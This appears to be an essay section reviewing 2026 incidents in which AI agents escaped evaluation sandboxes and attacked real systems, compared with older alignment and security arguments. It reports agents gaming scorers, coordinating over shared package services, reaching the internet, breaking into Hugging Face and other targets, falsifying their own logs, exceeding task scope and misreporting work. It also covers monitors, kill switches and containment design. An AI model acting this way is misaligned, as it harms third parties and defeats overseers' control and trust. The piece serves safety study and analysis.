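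OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how the agents got around the isolation. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

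The agents were trying to get a passing score. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already got the right flag by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they got it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got the flag, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

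Nick Hay had predicted something similar about AIXI and its reward channel. These agents were far less powerful than AIXI, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, but many others joined after noting in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. A better description of the task's boundary might not have stopped them, because they already knew they were crossing it.

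OpenAI found that training was part of the cause. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward when it succeeds, and this model had sometimes earned rewards by cheating. Cheating and probing the infrastructure became more common over at least one of the training runs that produced it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested the same explanation in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to that degree.

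This is better evidence than evolution for Yudkowsky's claim that training produces mismatched goals. It also suggests that developers can reduce the mismatch. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in the spring of 2026, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use and fixed those tasks before using them again. Anthropic does not think cheating in training explains every alignment failure.

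OpenAI's later tests support the same conclusion. OpenAI measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during these tasks, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Although OpenAI designed the test after the incident and with it in mind, the result still shows that the same trained model can behave very differently in different settings, which makes it hard to describe a model's goals as one fixed quantity.

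### A repair that lasted about a day

The agents' access was also part of the problem. Many sandboxes shared one service for installing software, often with the same login. METR notes that agents could post on the main message board with only the permissions they needed to install packages. Those permissions satisfied least privilege in the narrow sense, but the agents' authority included talking to a thousand other agents, and they also learned to reach the internet through the service's own connection.

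This kind of sharing goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, which is absent from MIRI's writing. A designer following the principle could have given each group of sandboxes a separate, read-only supply of packages. The agents would have tried just as hard to get a passing score, but they would have had a harder time finding one another.

The history in OpenAI's technical report on the incident resembles penetrate and patch. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the service failed on July 4, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. Evaluations resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had built a new message board and found another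 way to the internet.

Arbital's phrase "nearest unblocked strategy" describes this well. Arbital's writers also wanted designers to treat any escape attempt as a sign that an assumption was false. MIRI's writers did take this part of the security mindset from computer security, and it would have been useful to OpenAI, which had such a sign in May, six weeks before the attack. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have prompted an earlier response.

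OpenAI eventually changed the design by removing the package service from that research environment and putting workloads in stronger sandboxes. It also wants to arrange its network so that a break-in at one workload doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company reduced standing privileges, which are access rights an account keeps even when it isn't using them.

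Compartments made a visible difference elsewhere in the incident. At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 servers and found credentials there that gave them access to further systems. They also took over a customer's container, a sealed-off workspace, at the cloud company Modal, but Modal told OpenAI that its platform's isolation had held. The agents had the same aims in both cases, but one comparison between two companies isn't enough to establish how much of the difference was due to architecture.

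The incident also bears on whether AIs would cooperate against the people who set them to work separately. Bayesian Investor doubted that AIs at roughly human level would cooperate as closely as Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences. These agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. They also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. A shared problem and somewhere to write were enough for them to cooperate, without proofs about each other's code or a bargain over the universe.

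The agents' messages to each other could also act as prompt injections. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. So an agent pursuing the wrong goal can send hostile text to a more scrupulous one. OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorized instructions. A design like CaMeL's would also keep other agents' messages away from the model that makes the plan.

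### A connection that was supposed to be closed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. At the end of July, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into real systems during security tests. It later found an earlier incident involving a fourth model. All four incidents took place in environments built by the same outside partner. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's alignment assessment, published after the fourth discovery, gives these accounts:

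| Model | How it interpreted its situation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. | It published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database. |
| Internal research model | It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. | It broke into other people's accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real. |
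| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet examined its reasoning in the same depth. | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It changed its view after rerunning the models from points in the original records, with some of the evidence altered. Mythos 5 mostly continued when the researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most of the reruns.

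Anthropic now identifies two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they were willing to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A single correct setting would have protected the victims from models with either fault.

Nobody had made sure that the setting was correct. The mistake let the models reach the internet after they had been told there was none, which gave them a reason to treat real websites as simulated. Anthropic therefore asks its partners to check the isolation before every evaluation, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In the loss model's terms, the wrong setting raised both the chance that a model would exceed its authority and the chance that it would behave badly.

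These evaluations accidentally ran Arbital's test of an AI that unexpectedly gets internet access, and the models failed. Anthropic draws nearly the same conclusion as Arbital, that Claude should behave well when the other layers of defence fail. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 an internet connection for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions there too, although no barrier had failed.

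Anthropic then built a simulated version of the problem. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. If those rates held in practice, the improvement would prevent as much harm as finding and closing five of every eight connections left open by mistake. Anthropic is cautious about the result because the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

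The tests also showed how two defenses can share a weakness, like Coral's seven keys on one disk. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for recklessness. Those monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Another set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behavior.

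Anthropic had begun a large security effort in April 2026. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and retired shared internal services. These measures fit Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, but the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. During this work, a model with its safeguards removed was running on another organisation's systems.

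### A model that didn't wait for permission

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two respects, in an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it had a problem with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It continued tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

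Yudkowsky's whitelist required the opposite behavior. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that such a rule can fail when only the model's restraint enforces it. Software outside the model could block any tool the user hasn't approved, whatever the model tries to do. But an agent that works all day on someone's computer would then interrupt them constantly, which was Christiano's complaint about approval. It is therefore still useful to have a model that can judge when to ask, even if other software enforces the user's decision.

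The dishonesty also matters for access, because a user who approves one step at a time relies on the agent's account of the previous steps. If that account is misleading, the approval can be meaningless. OpenAI's decision is mild evidence for testing goals before granting access, since the company found both faults before the model reached the public. It also shows that a newer model can have worse goals, or at least worse habits, than the one before it.

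### Goals and limits in developers' plans

Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* had already proposed using both remedies, as two lines of defence against an AI with the wrong goals. Developers first try to build an aligned model, through better training and through oversight in which AI helps people judge an AI's work. They then add security measures around it, such as monitoring and access control, which can limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway.

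OpenAI's guidelines of September 29, 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, turn a similar combination into a list of tasks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Engineers already write safety cases in other industries where failures kill people. Coral's "safety-story" closely resembles a safety case, but a safety case also has to satisfy reviewers. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

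*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning. Under these guidelines, developers should fix tasks that reward cheating, use their own models to attack the sandboxes and find gaps, and store agents' records where nobody can edit them afterwards. Yudkowsky suggested this kind of record-keeping in 2001 with his "poor man's flight recorder". It had a practical use by 2026, when METR found that agents had researched how to falsify their own records and had succeeded in small ways in about 7% of those it evaluated.

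Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted developers to treat any attempt at misbehavior as an incident, even if a barrier stopped it. Arbital's discussion of the airgap expresses the same view.

The newest of these documents, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), explains how the company's defences change once a model is in use. During training, OpenAI can't yet rely on the model's alignment, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring, and gives frontier models no live internet access. When employees and customers start using the model, the model needs more access to be useful, and OpenAI then depends more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. The theorem prover and the government's adviser differed in the same way.

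MIRI's writers would probably object that OpenAI has the order backwards, because it runs a search it doesn't trust and relies on containment. OpenAI could answer that it can't train a model without running it, and that nobody has a method that guarantees good goals in advance. According to Arbital, the alternative is to wait. OpenAI did pause work more than once in 2026, but it used the pauses to repair its models and their containment rather than to solve alignment.

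The containment still had gaps after the repairs. On September 20, a model in training got limited internet access because of a network configuration mistake. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch is part of the system that runs the models, so research projects don't have to provide their own. It also doesn't depend on the model wanting a shutdown button, at least while the model runs only on OpenAI's computers. Deciding to use the switch may take much longer. In August, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they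 had to pause the work. If those targets still apply, the 35 seconds could be about 1% of the total delay.

Limits of this kind use computing power and slow work down. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches, and the stricter sandboxes delayed its research. The response to an earlier case was less burdensome. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways that existing tests hadn't covered. The company wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

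### More capable systems

The boundaries that failed in 2026 belonged to large, ordinary systems: a package service with undiscovered flaws, a test environment with the wrong setting, and a network with a faulty rule. These failures confirm that a capable agent will find such holes, but they are much weaker evidence about a small verified kernel like seL4.

The agents were also unusually easy to study because they wrote down reasoning that investigators could read, which is the source of most of what investigators know about their aims. OpenAI found that its monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face if the monitors had been running on these evaluations. But Anthropic warns that models don't always write down everything that affects their decisions. A far more capable AI might leave fewer traces, and then good behavior in tests and a lack of alerts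 from monitors would be weaker evidence of safety than they are today. Yudkowsky's strongest claims are about such AIs, so experience with current agents can't confirm or refute them.

OpenAI's leaders have begun to argue that such a system, even if fully aligned, could escape human control if people were far from understanding what it could do. The Greek site InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, propose limiting how far AI may surpass human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of ability, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew.

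The proposal resembles Yudkowsky's 2017 advice to suspend an improving AI at a set point, and it also needs a measure that works. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *n* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

If a model assigns two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, and a better predictor would score lower. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare, and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.
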